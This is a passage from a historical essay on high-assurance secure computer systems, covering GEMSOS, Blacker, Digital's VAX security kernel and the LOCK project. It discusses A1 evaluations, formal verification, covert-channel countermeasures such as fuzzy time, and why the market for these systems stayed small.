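Customers would not pay for the proof that an A1 rating required, and the product line survived by dropping it. Lipner reports that later versions went through several evaluations in the 1990s, and that the machines were renamed XTS while the operating system remained STOP. In 2014 the defence contractor BAE Systems was still selling an updated version as STOP-OS. Lipner called it the only survivor of the high-assurance systems that the Orange Book was meant to produce.

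### GEMSOS

After retiring from the Air Force, Schell went into business selling the kind of high-assurance systems he had been asking others to build. *An Interview with Roger R. Schell* (Charles Babbage Institute, 2012) describes a series of these commercial ventures that he led. Gemini Computers was the company behind his kernel, the Gemini Multiprocessing Secure Operating System (GEMSOS).

Gemini used Intel processors, whereas Honeywell had built special hardware. This was a smaller compromise than it might seem, because Intel had borrowed from Multics. Two Intel designers wrote in 1986 that Multics had inspired the 286 processor's protection mechanism, a passage often quoted by Aesec, which now owns the GEMSOS business. GEMSOS was one of the few systems to use the segments and rings that this mechanism provided. Because it ran on a mass-market processor, GEMSOS could also, in principle,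 move to each new generation of chips, which Multics could not.

The vendor, Aesec, gives the fullest description of the design in *GEMSOS Security Kernel RTOS* (RTOS stands for real-time operating system). The kernel has 14 layers with no loops in the dependencies between them, so an evaluator can check each layer by relying on the layers below it. Each internal data structure is accessible to only one module. Device drivers, which change with every new piece of hardware, run outside the trusted computing base, but the kernel still checks what they may access. These choices limit how much an evaluator must recheck after a change.

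The design was also meant to be fast. Up to eight processors can run inside the kernel at the same time, because the kernel locks only small pieces of its data and only briefly. Aesec calls the result high-performance but publishes no measurements with the claim.

A program running at Top Secret can read Secret data directly through GEMSOS, since the Bell-LaPadula rules permit reading down. Aesec contrasts this with a separation kernel, a simpler kind that only keeps partitions of a machine apart. On a separation kernel, any sharing between levels needs new trusted code that has to be written and certified. The contrast is fair for reading down, but moving information from a higher level to a lower one still needs a trusted program on GEMSOS, as on any other kernel.

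Gemini sold the kernel in a product called the Gemini Trusted Network Processor, which evaluators rated A1 in a report with a 1994 serial number. They assessed it under a 1987 document that applied the Orange Book to networks. Under that scheme GEMSOS was an "M-component", meaning that it supplied mandatory access control (the labels and the rules). File systems, databases, network software, discretionary access control and auditing belonged in layers above it. The rating therefore certified the hardest part of a secure system, but a buyer who wanted a computer to work on still had to find most of the software.

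Smith (2001), in *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System*, makes the same complaint about all the vendors' A1 products. They tended to be costly and specialised and did not support the programming interfaces of familiar operating systems, so existing applications would not run on them without changes. None attracted a market outside a very narrow, defence-oriented community. Smith worked for Secure Computing, which developed a rival kernel, but its customers were in the same community, and the description matches the other accounts of SCOMP.

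### What became of the kernel

Aesec repeatedly cites three deployments of GEMSOS in its literature. The National Security Agency used the kernel in Blacker. The British Ministry of Defence used it in guards for CHOTS, an office automation system. Guards control what passes between networks of different classifications. The Pentagon used it in a communications processor that stood between users and several large IBM mainframes, each at its own security level.

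The last of these is close to the job SCOMP was first meant to do for Multics. In all three cases GEMSOS was part of a larger system that an organisation had already decided to build, and the people using the terminals had no reason to know it was there.

Aesec says that its deployed systems never needed a security patch, even in contested networks. That would be a remarkable record, and the design makes it believable, but the claim comes from the vendor and covers only a few installations in military settings. The only attackers who mattered there would not have published their results.

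Schell was president of Aesec by 2012. The company sells GEMSOS to equipment makers and system integrators rather than to end users, and it offers them tools, training and help in moving the kernel to a particular chip. One product it proposed shows how this was supposed to work. Aesec's *GemSeal Guard* starts from an organisation whose only wiring between two places belongs to a sensitive network, but which wants to carry unclassified traffic, say from a camera, between them. A guard stands at each end:

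1. The first guard takes in a packet from the unclassified side and computes a cryptographic seal from the packet's contents, the label of the network it came from and a secret key.
2. It sends the packet and the seal across the sensitive network.
3. The second guard recomputes the seal for an unclassified destination. If the two match, the packet did come from the unclassified side and nobody has altered it, so the guard lets it out.
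4. A packet that originated on the sensitive network has no valid seal, and the guard drops it.

Most of the guard's software, including the code that handles network protocols, does not need to be trusted. Only two new functions do, one that applies seals and one that checks them before release. This shows what a kernel is for, and also that traffic leaving a sensitive network needs some trusted code even when the kernel is rated A1.

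Aesec had built a demonstration of the guard with a pre-production version of the kernel. In its list of next steps, it asked the customer to sponsor moving to new hardware and accrediting the result. A kernel vendor without a mass market had little choice, but these terms put the expense back on the buyer, usually a government office that could get an ordinary firewall immediately.

According to Aesec's *The Power of Verifiable Protection*, the company had updated GEMSOS for modern hardware by 2021. The A1 rating applies to an earlier version. Aesec was presenting GEMSOS as the only commercial operating system that could withstand attacks such as Stuxnet and SolarWinds, and the customers it named were still the three above.

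Lipner's statement that SCOMP's descendant was the only survivor can still be right if a survivor means a finished system that an office can order, since Aesec was selling a kernel for others to build on. Weissman and Levin (2011), in *Lessons Learned from Building a High-Assurance Crypto Gateway*, named GEMSOS and a newer product, Integrity, among the "relatively few choices" of accredited platforms for a computer that had to handle several classification levels, and warned designers that building their own would take years.

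### Blacker

The Defense Department replaced Autodin II with an encrypted network called the Defense Data Network. Planners expected early encryption devices to serve users at a single security level, and a later generation, Blacker, to connect trusted computers across levels. The System Development Corporation (SDC), a RAND offshoot in California, began developing Blacker in 1984. In *If A1 Is the Answer, What Was the Question?*, Marvin Schaefer recalls that when he trained at SDC, most of its money came from the Defense Department and other government agencies. SDC had also been on the team that won the Autodin II contract, where it learned a hard lesson in formal verification.

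Clark Weissman of SDC described that lesson to Pottinger in 1993. On SDC's early projects, formal specialists wrote specifications and threw them "over the wall" to the programmers. Most programmers had never seen the notation. They treated the specifications as a strange kind of code and could not understand them or prove anything about them.

The company then gave the whole job to skilled mathematicians, and this failed in another way. The mathematicians and programmers worked separately and raced each other, and the programmers finished first. The code diverged from the detailed design document, nobody updated it, and the mathematicians ended up deriving their formal specification from the finished code. A proof about such a specification shows only that somebody can describe the existing program in a way that satisfies the model. This is almost exactly the practice that Boyer and Moore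 attacked in 1985.

On Blacker, SDC required the programmers to take classes in the formal notation and the formal team to train on the programming tools and methods. The formal team also served as the project's quality control and had to read all the specifications and design documents, and later the code of each unit. Weissman credits their "many hours of 'burned eyeballs'" with uncovering problems early.

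This depended on people reading carefully, so it was not a code proof, and Weissman gave no count of the errors they found. But it answers a good part of Boyer and Moore's objection, because the people who proved the design also knew what the program did and could see when it differed from the design.

The proofs remained difficult. A specification needs enough detail for its proof to be useful, but not so much that the proof becomes impossible, and the number of invariants, the conditions that must hold in every state, has to meet both requirements. The team wrote and proved its specifications about three times on average before finding this balance, a task Weissman called "still an art".

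Blacker received its A1 rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation, which must have overlapped with much of the development. Blacker's purpose was encryption, but SDC did not prove the encryption functions against a formal model, because it knew of no one who had done so in practice and its contract was for a product rather than for research. The proof covered the access rules, which belonged to what the NSA called COMPUSEC (computer security). The encryption side, COMSEC, had its own much older tradition of assurance.

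The two traditions also differed on secrecy. Computer security people wanted outside experts to read their designs, so SDC kept the overall system specifications unclassified, though for official use only, and held most of its staff to the lowest clearance it could. But the specifications of individual devices were classified Secret or higher. Weissman presented a paper on Blacker's engineering at a 1988 conference, but it was not cleared for publication until 1992. For several years, other firms trying for A1 could not read a full account of how SDC had repaired the method.

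### Labels on a network

The Bell-LaPadula model fits a time-sharing computer, where it is usually clear that a program is a subject and a file is an object. On a network the distinction is less clear, and Weissman's team had to go back to first principles in many cases.

One example is eSS, a later encryption system that Weissman and Levin describe. Every host computer sits behind an encryption gateway and has one fixed security label. A separate controller knows the labels, decides which pairs of hosts may communicate, and gives the gateways of each permitted pair a key that no one else has. Everything a gateway sends into the network is encrypted, so the designers could treat the network between gateways as unclassified. Ordinary hosts don't enforce the security rules, so the parts that need scrutiny are the controller, the gateways and any host that handles more than one level.

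The designers then realized that pings would cause a problem. Routers send these short test messages to find out whether a machine is working, and the machine answers. A router outside the gateway is unclassified and has no keys, so an answer from a Secret host would travel from Secret to Unclassified, which breaks the second rule. Refusing to answer would disrupt the network's routine management. The designers called this a "show stopper". They solved it by having the unclassified side of the gateway send the router a generic reply while the classified side dealt separately with queries from its host, so nothing crossed between the two sides. Message lengths posed a similar problem, since an observer on the network could see them and a Trojan horse could vary them to send a code. The gateways therefore made every message the same length.

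Problems of this kind are awkward but limited in number on a single-purpose device, whereas a general-purpose computer has them with every shared resource its users might think of.

### Four ratings, and one kernel in two of them

Smith writes that SCOMP, GEMSOS and a multilevel secure local network from Boeing were the only vendor products to complete A1 evaluations, and does not mention Blacker. MacKenzie and Pottinger state that Blacker received an A1 rating, and they quote the man who led its engineering.

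Smith was most likely listing only A1 products that vendors developed at the government's invitation and offered for sale, since the sentence comes in a passage about those vendors. Blacker came out of a government programme to equip a government network, and no one offered it for sale in that way. This reading fits Lipner's table of Orange Book evaluations, which shows four at A1 between 1984 and 1998. Those could be Smith's three products plus Blacker, but the table gives only numbers, and one of the four could instead be a repeat evaluation.

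Boeing's network is the least documented of the four. Its rating shows that a large defence contractor could earn A1 for a network as well as for an operating system. According to Smith, its market was no wider than the others'.

The four systems were also not fully independent, because Blacker contained GEMSOS. Aesec states that the NSA embedded the kernel in specialised cryptographic hardware and used it for Blacker's key management and distribution, which controlled who got which key. Aesec also says that evaluators examined GEMSOS in that custom hardware as well as in Gemini's own products. MacKenzie and Pottinger do not mention this, and Aesec has an interest in the claim. But there is no good reason to doubt it, since it is specific, Aesec has repeated it for years, and it concerns a programme whose engineers were still publishing in the field. GEMSOS therefore passed an A1 evaluation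 inside Blacker in 1991, about three years before the Gemini network processor earned its own rating.

| System | Who paid for the development | Buyers | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOMP | Air Force, then ARPA, with Honeywell | Under 30 sold, to the defence market | Successors aimed for B3; BAE still sold STOP-OS in 2014 |
| GEMSOS | Gemini Computers, a private firm | Blacker, the Pentagon, the British Ministry of Defence | Aesec still offered it to equipment makers in 2021 |
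| Blacker | The US government, through a contract with SDC | The Defense Data Network | Rated A1 in 1991 and deployed |
| Boeing's secure network | Boeing, as a vendor | A narrow defence market | Completed its A1 evaluation |

### One buyer or many

The biggest difference between Blacker and SCOMP was how many people had to agree to adopt them. The Defense Department ran one network and could decide once how to protect it, while SCOMP depended on dozens of separate offices each choosing an unfamiliar computer over a familiar one. An office that chose SCOMP benefited only if it would otherwise have paid for workarounds, and even then it had to replace or rewrite its software. Blacker's encryption devices could go between the existing computers and the network, leaving most of those computers unchanged.

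A proof costs nearly the same whether a firm sells ten machines or ten thousand. If the proof and the evaluation together cost $3 million (an invented figure, for the arithmetic only), they would add $100,000 to the price of each of 30 machines but only $300 to each of 10,000. Honeywell had to recover the cost of proof and evaluation from sales, and a high price kept sales low. For Blacker the cost was part of a contract, so no additional customers had to pay for the proof.

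Blacker took about seven years from the start of development to its rating. In that time, an open-market vendor's hardware would have gone out of date while its competitors released several new models. Blacker's hardware aged too, but its customer was the Defense Department, and the agency that rated it also deployed it, so the buyer had no rival product to switch to.

The law may also have discouraged the wider market. Smith heard defence officials call multilevel computers "felony boxes", because anyone who set up a system that leaked classified data could face serious legal penalties. It was therefore safer for an individual security officer to keep separate machines, at the taxpayer's expense, than to run a multilevel computer.

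Autodin II had already shown that a single committed buyer does not guarantee success. That network relied on a kernel in its switches, whereas Blacker put high assurance only into the encryption devices and the equipment that supplied their keys. The Orange Book had also defined verification by then, so the customer knew what it meant by the term. Blacker does not prove commercial success, however. MacKenzie and Pottinger do not say how many devices were installed, and reaching the field after seven years is a much lower standard than having to cover its costs as a commercial product.

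GEMSOS is the most useful comparison because the same kernel was offered both as a general-purpose platform and as a component for government projects. As a platform, it attracted few applications. The kernel was worth buying when a government had already decided to pay for a guard, a front end or an encryption system, because the project needed a trustworthy core and developing a new one would have taken years.

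## The VAX security kernel: finished enough to test, then cancelled

Blacker had a government customer from the start, while the VAX security kernel never had one but was backed by Digital Equipment Corporation, a large and successful manufacturer. Digital made the VAX, one of the best-known computer families of the 1980s, and VMS, its main operating system. Stephen Walker's plan depended on companies like Digital building secure versions of what they already sold. Digital's attempt at an A1 rating was therefore a better test of the plan than SCOMP, which had come out of a government research contract, or Gemini, which was a small specialist.

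The people involved knew the field well. In *Oral history interview with Steven B. Lipner* (2012), Lipner recalls serving on the Anderson panel, overseeing mathematical work on security at MITRE, and then helping to lead Digital's A1 project. He was the manager who eventually cancelled it. Paul Karger, one of the developers, had broken into Multics with Roger Schell.

### Why Digital imitated the machine and not VMS

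Digital began planning better security for the VAX in mid-1979. Its engineers first improved VMS itself and had a prototype in 1980. Digital later sold the results partly in ordinary VMS and partly in an add-on called the VMS Security Enhancement Service, which had labels for secrecy and integrity. Even with labels, VMS was too large to analyse, so a high rating would need a kernel underneath it.

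The usual way to put a kernel under an existing operating system was to write an emulator, a layer that offers the same services as the original system so that programs run unchanged. *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture* (1990), by Karger, Zurko and colleagues, explains why Digital rejected this approach. An emulator for VMS would have cost about as much to develop as VMS, and Digital would have had to update it whenever VMS changed. It would have run more slowly than VMS and would probably have come under export controls, so it could not have replaced the ordinary product, and Digital would have had to maintain both. Customers also increasingly wanted Unix software, which would have required a second emulator.

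Instead, the engineers chose a virtual machine monitor, a program that makes one physical computer behave like several, each able to run its own operating system. A monitor imitates the hardware, whose interface is much simpler than an operating system's and changes much less often. With a few modifications, VMS and ULTRIX-32, Digital's version of Unix, could both run on it, even at the same time. Neither had to be trustworthy, because the monitor kept the virtual machines apart. Other researchers had proposed the idea years earlier, and KVM/370 had been an attempt at it on IBM mainframes.

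VAX customers could therefore keep their existing software, unlike buyers of SCOMP or GEMSOS, so a shortage of applications would not explain any failure of the VAX kernel to sell.

### Fitting four rings into three

A virtual machine monitor has to control everything that affects the whole computer. It normally does this by running each guest operating system with less privilege than the guest was written to expect. When the guest tries a sensitive instruction, one that reads or changes the processor's privileged state, the hardware stops it and hands control to the monitor, an event called a trap. The monitor then reproduces the instruction's effect, but only inside the virtual machine. The computer scientists Popek and Goldberg had stated that, for this to work, every sensitive instruction must trap when unprivileged code executes it.

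The VAX did not meet this condition. One instruction gave any program a copy of the processor's status word, which includes the program's privilege level. Two others, one for checking access to memory and one for returning from an interrupt, were also sensitive but did not trap. Ordinary instructions could read and write the page tables, which record who may use each piece of memory.

Digital could fix this because it designed the processor. Its engineers changed the microcode, the low-level program inside the processor that carries out its instructions. They added a bit to the status word to mark when the processor was running a virtual machine, and changed the sensitive instructions so that they trapped when the bit was set.

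The protection rings were a harder problem. The VAX had four (user, supervisor, executive and kernel, from least to most privileged), and VMS used them all. The monitor had to keep the kernel ring for itself, which left three for a guest operating system designed to use four. Goldberg had studied this problem and found no satisfactory answer. With his software methods, the guest could detect its real ring number, and his hardware method always needed one more ring than the machine had.

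Digital's solution, called ring compression, was to run the guest's two most privileged rings in one real ring:

| Ring the guest believes it is using | Real ring |
|---|---|
| User | User |
| Supervisor | Supervisor |
| Executive | Executive |
| Kernel | Executive |

Only the security kernel ran in the real kernel ring. To hide this from the guest operating system, the engineers added a register that held the guest's apparent ring number. Any instruction that could have revealed the real ring number now either read this register or trapped to the security kernel, which supplied the result an ordinary VAX would have given. For example, VMS's kernel-mode code actually ran in executive mode, but when it checked the current ring, the result was "kernel".

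Merging two rings also required the security kernel to open each guest's kernel memory to code in the guest's executive ring. VMS did not rely on the barrier between these rings for security, since it already let any program in executive mode switch to kernel mode. It used the barrier only to limit the damage from bugs. ULTRIX-32 did not use executive mode. Ring compression therefore made VMS slightly less robust against its own errors, but it did not weaken the separation between virtual machines.

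Digital took a different shortcut for input and output. A VAX program controls a disk or printer by reading and writing special memory addresses. A monitor that imitated the devices exactly would have to step in at every one of those reads and writes, which had slowed the UCLA group's virtual machine monitor on the PDP-11. In Digital's version, the guest operating system put all the details of an operation in agreed places in memory and then made a single call to the security kernel. VMS and ULTRIX-32 needed new device drivers for this, but the drivers did not have to be trusted. Karger and colleagues put the work at a small number of engineer-years, no more than Digital typically needed to support a new VAX processor.

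This method tied the security kernel to particular machines. The kernel ran on the VAX 8530, 8550, 8700, 8800 and 8810, but not on the 8820, 8830 or 8840, because their microcode and consoles were different. The developers met their goal of using commercial hardware with no special changes except to the microcode, but each different VAX design might still need its own changes.

### Labels on whole machines

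Most systems that applied the Bell-LaPadula model treated running programs as subjects and files as objects. The VAX kernel applied the rules to larger units. Its main subjects were virtual machines, and its main objects were virtual disks, each a portion of a real disk that appears as a whole disk to a guest operating system.

Each had a label with a secrecy part, which followed Bell and LaPadula's model, and an integrity part, which followed Kenneth Biba's. Biba's model roughly reverses Bell and LaPadula's rules so that less trustworthy programs and data cannot contaminate more trustworthy ones. Owners could also restrict access through lists of permitted users.

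A user logged in to a Server, a small trusted program inside the security kernel, over a trusted path, a connection that no other program could intercept or imitate. The user then asked the Server to connect the terminal to a particular virtual machine. If the user had the right to use that machine, the kernel made the connection, and the user then worked in ordinary VMS or ULTRIX.

The design treated users' programs as hostile, as Bernard Peters had asked in 1967. A user could run any program inside a virtual machine, but an attacker who took over its copy of VMS would gain nothing beyond that machine, except perhaps the chance to interfere with other virtual machines that shared its disk volumes.

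But the kernel gave each virtual disk a single security label and did not distinguish between the files on it. An unclassified memo written in a Secret virtual machine was therefore stored on a Secret disk and treated as Secret. To keep unclassified work unclassified, the user had to switch to another virtual machine. This was a clumsy way to handle documents of many classifications, but the simpler rules gave the kernel's designers less to analyse.

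### Fuzzy time

The kernel kept virtual machines apart, but they still competed for the same hardware. The larger VAXes had several processors that shared one bus to main memory. A Trojan horse in a Top Secret virtual machine could flood the bus with memory requests to send a 1 and stay quiet to send a 0. A partner program in an unclassified virtual machine, running on another processor, could read the message by timing its own memory accesses, which made the bus a fast covert channel.

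Hu, who worked at Digital, developed a countermeasure called fuzzy time. To read a timing channel, the receiver needs a clock to compare against. Fuzzy time takes away the accuracy of every clock that a program in a virtual machine can use. It works as follows:

1. The security kernel varies the interval between clock ticks at random, around an average of 20 milliseconds.
2. It holds back all other events, such as incoming data or the completion of a disk operation, until the next tick. Otherwise a program could use a steady stream of such events as a substitute clock.
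3. The receiver can now time its memory accesses only against a slow and irregular clock. A brief slowdown on the bus falls somewhere between two ticks, and the receiver cannot measure it precisely.

Digital's developers reported that fuzzy time cut the worst timing channel more than a hundredfold, to under 10 bits per second, while using 5 to 6 percent of the processor's time. This implies an original rate of roughly 1,000 bits per second, fast enough to leak a 2,000-character page in about 16 seconds. At 10 bits per second, the same page takes almost 27 minutes. The Orange Book's guidance on covert channels treated more than 100 bits per second as high and less than one as acceptable in most settings, so the worst channel had gone from well above the upper threshold to between the two. That was a large improvement for so little processor time, but a channel of 10 bits per second could still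 leak a 56-bit encryption key, the standard length at the time, in about six seconds.

The remaining leak may also have been larger than Digital thought. Trostle (1993), working on a MITRE project for an Air Force research centre, built a mathematical model of an operating system with fuzzy time. With ticks averaging 20 milliseconds apart, as in the VAX kernel, the modelled channel carried about 50 bits per second, or one bit per tick. Trostle suggested several remedies, including redesigning the scheduler, which decides which program runs next.

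The two figures do not necessarily contradict each other. Digital's was for the worst channel its engineers knew about, while Trostle's was a model's prediction that a real Trojan horse might never reach. But a countermeasure against one channel can leave another open, and an evaluator would have had good reason to ask Digital about the channel Trostle described. Trostle also examined a network in which every machine but one used fuzzy time. An outside computer with an accurate clock is a threat to the method because the kernel cannot make that clock fuzzy.

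*Eliminating Fine Grained Timers in Xen* (Vattikonda, Das and Shacham, 2011) later applied the idea to cloud computing, where customers who do not know each other rent virtual machines on the same hardware. Xen is a virtual machine monitor for ordinary PC-style processors, which let programs read a very precise counter of processor cycles. It was therefore unclear at first whether Digital's approach would work on them.

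### A kernel that ran its own developers' work

Earlier kernels, apart from SCOMP, had mostly been research prototypes. Digital's developers wanted to learn how much more effort and complexity a production-quality kernel would take. Their stated goals included acceptable speed and everything a commercial software product needs.

The developers built the kernel in a locked laboratory, which made it harder for an outsider to plant a trap door like the one Karger and Schell had left in Multics.

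By 1990 they also did all the kernel's development in virtual machines running on the kernel itself, on a VAX 8800. On a typical day about 40 engineers and managers logged in to edit text, compile programs, build new versions of the system and format documents. Karger and colleagues believed it was the first security kernel to support its own development team, and described it as responsive and reliable enough for a group with strict deadlines.

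This is better evidence than a laboratory demonstration, because a kernel that crashed or ran slowly would have delayed its own development. But the users were unusually forgiving, since they could fix whatever annoyed them. They were also all developing software, so their experience is weak evidence of how an office handling documents of several classifications would have found it.

The kernel had grown to almost 50,000 executable statements, compared with about 20,000 lines for SCOMP's kernel and trusted software together and the 26,000 lines that the Guardian researchers had projected for a Multics kernel.

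Size made the proof harder. The developers wrote their formal specification in Ina Jo, the language of the verification tools from the System Development Corporation, which built Blacker. The specification would have run to more than 12,000 lines, but the team never completed it. According to one account from inside the project, the formal work never achieved "ideal coupling" with the development of the system. The System Development Corporation had the same problem before Blacker.

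The VAX kernel might have earned an A1 rating, but this is uncertain. It had the security features, layered design and controlled development that A1 required, and the National Computer Security Center was already analysing its design. But A1 differs from B3 mainly in the formal evidence it requires, and that evidence was unfinished. The developers were confident that they could complete it, and they may have been right, but nobody had yet checked the result.

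### Nine years, at Digital's expense

Digital conceived the project in 1981, and a feasibility study supported it in 1982. A research prototype of the kernel was running by 1984. The full field test, with customers outside the company, did not begin until late 1989, and Digital cancelled the project in 1990.

More than half of that time fell between the prototype and the field test. During those years Digital's team turned a working kernel into a product that customers could install and manage, with the documents and controls that evaluators would expect. The Anderson panel had taken this step from research to product for granted.

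Digital paid for the engineers and machines over the nine years, as Walker's plan intended. Neither Lipner nor the developers mention a government development contract, and Lipner discussed the cost of continuing as money Digital would have to earn back from customers. The government contributed indirectly. Security agencies had helped to fund verification tools of the kind the team used, the developers had learned from the government-funded KVM/370, and the centre's evaluators worked at public expense.

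The development cost can only be guessed from the size of the team. If the team stayed near 40 people from the prototype to the field test, those five years alone took about 200 person-years. If Digital had sold only as many machines as SCOMP did, fewer than 30, each sale would have had to pay for nearly seven person-years of development, as well as the hardware, sales staff and evaluation. Digital would have needed to sell 2,000 machines to reduce the development work to a tenth of a person-year per machine.

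### Two accounts of the cancellation

In a 1991 retrospective, Karger and his fellow developers described the kernel as capable of an A1 rating and reported "a highly successful external field test". They also wrote that many customers were interested, and some people on the project thought there were enough potential users to justify selling it.

Lipner attributes the cancellation to an insufficient market. As the group manager, he took personal responsibility for the decision, which he considered better business than "shipping the product and living with an unprofitable offering". He did not say that the kernel had failed technically. Both sides could therefore be right about the kernel, and they disagree about how many people would have bought it.

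Lipner gave several reasons for expecting poor sales, starting with the hardware. By the time of the field test, the VAX models that could run the kernel were near the end of their product life, and were slow and expensive compared with the newest VAXes. The kernel could not simply be moved to a new model because it depended on specially modified microcode.

The second was the lack of support for Ethernet, the standard way of connecting computers within a building. Digital had left it out to save development time, and potential users complained. The kernel could handle network lines that each carried data of a single classification, but an ordinary office network connects many machines over shared wiring. Adding Ethernet would have meant extending the trusted software and the unfinished specification. It would also have raised the problem that Trostle later modelled, since other computers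 on the network would have had accurate clocks.

The third reason, Lipner pointed out, was that Digital's A1 system was built for time-sharing, while most customers had switched to workstations. This was probably the most serious of his objections, because time-sharing had created the need for multilevel security. Once each person had a separate computer, much of the sharing moved to the network and its servers. Offices could also keep classified work on its own workstations, though this took extra equipment and was less convenient.

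Export rules were the last obstacle. Lipner called the State Department's controls on operating systems rated B3 or A1 extremely onerous, and thought they would have hampered many sales, even to close NATO allies. Digital had thought export controls likely, which was one of its reasons for not building a VMS emulator. The controls would have left the security kernel with a much smaller sales territory than the rest of the VAX line, which Digital sold abroad.

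Digital had plans to fix the hardware, Ethernet and workstation problems, but Lipner recalled that the company "could not convince ourselves the market would ever repay" the cost. The nine years of work were already paid for, so the question in 1990 was whether sales would cover the remaining costs, which included newer hardware, networking, the rest of the specification and proofs, and the evaluation. Blacker's evaluation had taken five years. Lipner judged that sales would not cover even these remaining costs, which is a much more pessimistic conclusion than that the project as a whole would lose money.

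The developers' evidence of interest does little to counter this. A customer who is glad to try a secure system has not agreed to pay for one, or to accept an older, slower machine to get it. Honeywell had seen customers ask for strong security and then buy something weaker. Digital itself offered a cheaper option, the Security Enhancement Service, which already provided labels on ordinary VMS. Buyers who wanted the features but not the assurance evidence could get them without changing computers.

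The developers themselves had doubts about the market. They rejected the VMS emulator partly because its continuing costs would be "unacceptably high for the limited market for A1-secure systems", and their 1990 paper states twice that the kernel was a research effort that Digital did not promise to sell. Companies often print such disclaimers about unreleased products, so these do not show that the project was only ever research. But the emulator decision does show that the small market had already shaped the kernel's design, so Lipner did not come up with it afterwards as an excuse.

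Lipner's account is also more credible because he had worked towards such a system since the Anderson panel and had little reason to want the project to fail. But he made the decision himself, and Digital's sales forecast would be better evidence than his recollection. SCOMP's sales are an imperfect guide too, because SCOMP, unlike the VAX kernel, could not run VMS applications. A kernel for current VAXes, with Ethernet, might have sold better than SCOMP, but Digital did not have that product in 1990 and would have needed several more years and much more money to build it.

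The two sides later looked back on the project together in *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012). VAX/SVS is another name for the kernel, and Mary Ellen Zurko had been one of its developers. The paper covers lessons about access control, layering and verification, and about the reasons for the project's cancellation.

The kernel almost certainly never reached the market, although Smith's 2001 study of what high assurance cost described it as having become a commercial product on the VAX 8800. Lipner, who cancelled the project, says that Digital did not ship it, and Smith's own list of vendor products that completed A1 evaluations does not include it. The confusion may have arisen because the development team ran the kernel on a VAX 8800, which was a commercial computer.

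In 1990 the VAX kernel would have had few rivals. According to Lipner, only Multics and SCOMP had by then completed evaluations as general-purpose operating systems at B2 or above, and Honeywell had already discontinued Multics. Digital still did not think the opportunity was worth pursuing. IBM had come to a similar view of a less ambitious system, a B2 version of Xenix, which was a Unix system for personal computers. IBM built it in the mid-1980s, then stopped marketing it and gave it to Trusted Information Systems, a consulting company that Stephen Walker had founded after leaving the government. Trusted Information Systems took it through two B2 evaluations.

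## LOCK: what the assurance cost and what it found

LOCK, the Logical Coprocessing Kernel, left much better records than the VAX kernel, for which outsiders can only estimate Digital's spending. The National Computer Security Center started the project in 1987 to build a system that met or exceeded the A1 requirements, and Honeywell won the contract. Federal rules required the contractor to log its staff's hours against more than 318 separate tasks, and defence auditors reviewed the records. Smith, who worked on LOCK, sorted those hours into categories for his 2001 study and had senior members of the project check the results. Nothing comparable seems to exist for SCOMP, Blacker or the VAX kernel.

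Honeywell got out of computers in 1989, and Bull bought most of that business. According to Cryptosmith's *A Memoir of Secure Computing Corporation*, the Pentagon did not want a foreign company to own the two groups that built high-security systems. One was the SCOMP group in Virginia, and the other, about thirty people in Minnesota, became an independent firm called Secure Computing, which kept LOCK. By 1992 LOCK had cost about $23 million. That is close to the cost of the Anderson panel's $8 million prototype after inflation, since US consumer prices roughly tripled between 1972 and 1990.

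### A separate computer for security decisions

LOCK made its access decisions on a second computer, called SIDEARM, which was connected to the main one by fast shared memory. When a program tried to open a file, the main computer sent the request to SIDEARM, which held the authoritative copy of the access rules and wrote the audit records. Hostile software on the main computer therefore had little chance of reaching the rules, and the main processor could run other programs while one waited for a decision.

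Users worked in LOCK/ix, a version of Unix that the team rewrote to run without special privileges. Each user had a separate copy for each classification level they worked at. Even the Unix "superuser", who can normally do anything on the machine, had to obey LOCK's rules. LOCK users could run familiar Unix programs, unlike most buyers of earlier A1 systems.

Fewer than 1,000 lines of LOCK ran in the processor's most privileged mode. That part was as small as the Anderson panel had wanted, but the whole trusted computing base came to 115,887 lines, about 45,000 of which ran on SIDEARM. The total was more than twice the size of the VAX kernel, although the two teams may have counted differently.

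The government wanted LOCK to run at at least 80 percent of the speed of a comparable Unix system. After some tuning, it reached about 97 percent of the speed of the hardware vendor's own Unix machine on a commercial benchmark. The comparison favours LOCK a little, because the vendor's machine had a single processor and LOCK had SIDEARM as well. Even so, slowness is unlikely to explain why LOCK failed to find a wider market.

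### Type enforcement

LOCK had the usual classification labels and a second kind of mandatory control, type enforcement. Dick Kain and Earl Boebert, who had earlier worked on Multics at Honeywell, invented it. Type enforcement assigns every program to a domain and every file to a type. A table lists what programs in each domain may do with files of each type, such as read, write or execute them. Neither users nor privileged programs can override the table.

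Type enforcement can force data through a sequence of programs, which labels cannot do. Suppose a site wants to encrypt every message before it leaves. Drafts get one type and encrypted messages another. Only the encryption program may read drafts and write encrypted messages, and the program that sends mail may read encrypted messages but not drafts. Even if an attacker takes over the sending program, that program still cannot read the drafts. Boebert and Kain called this an assured pipeline.

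Type enforcement also reduced the danger from trusted programs such as print spoolers. Even if a program was exempt from the no-write-down rule, LOCK's table could restrict it to the few types of file it needed. The designers could therefore add trusted programs outside the kernel without giving each one access to the whole system.

### The price of the proofs

Smith's figures separate the hours spent on assurance from the hours of ordinary development:

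| Work | Ordinary development (hours) | Added for assurance (hours) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| System engineering | 28,848 | none counted | |
| Trusted software | 64,448 | 37,581 | 58% |
| LOCK/ix | 18,250 | none needed | |
| Encryption software | 19,490 | 6,582 | 34% |
| Integration and testing | 36,192 | none counted | |
| Total | 167,228 | 44,163 | 26% |

The 37,581 hours covered formal specifications, proofs and some checking of the code against the specifications. The encryption software had to meet separate government rules for cryptographic equipment, which required detailed analysis and documentation but no formal proof.

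Neither percentage is exact. The 58 percent is too high in one respect, because the trusted software also needed system engineering and testing, and Smith could not tell how many of those hours to assign to it. If it had taken the same share of them as of the coding hours, the increase would have been about 36 percent. The 26 percent leaves out 33,650 hours of project management and hardware work. Counting them as ordinary development lowers it to 22 percent.

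Other omissions make the figures too low. LOCK never went through an A1 evaluation, and the team checked only part of the code against the specifications. The records also include only tasks labeled as assurance, although assurance probably slowed ordinary programming too. Programmers produced 1.8 lines of trusted code an hour, compared with about four for the LOCK/ix kernel, partly because the LOCK/ix team was adapting existing Unix code, but also because the trusted code had to match a rigorous specification.

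Smith's percentages understate what high security would cost a manufacturer, because they compare LOCK with the same system minus its assurance work. A company that wanted a Unix computer to sell would have adapted Unix to its hardware and never built SIDEARM, whose software alone took 16,944 hours. Much of the "ordinary" development was therefore also a cost of high security.

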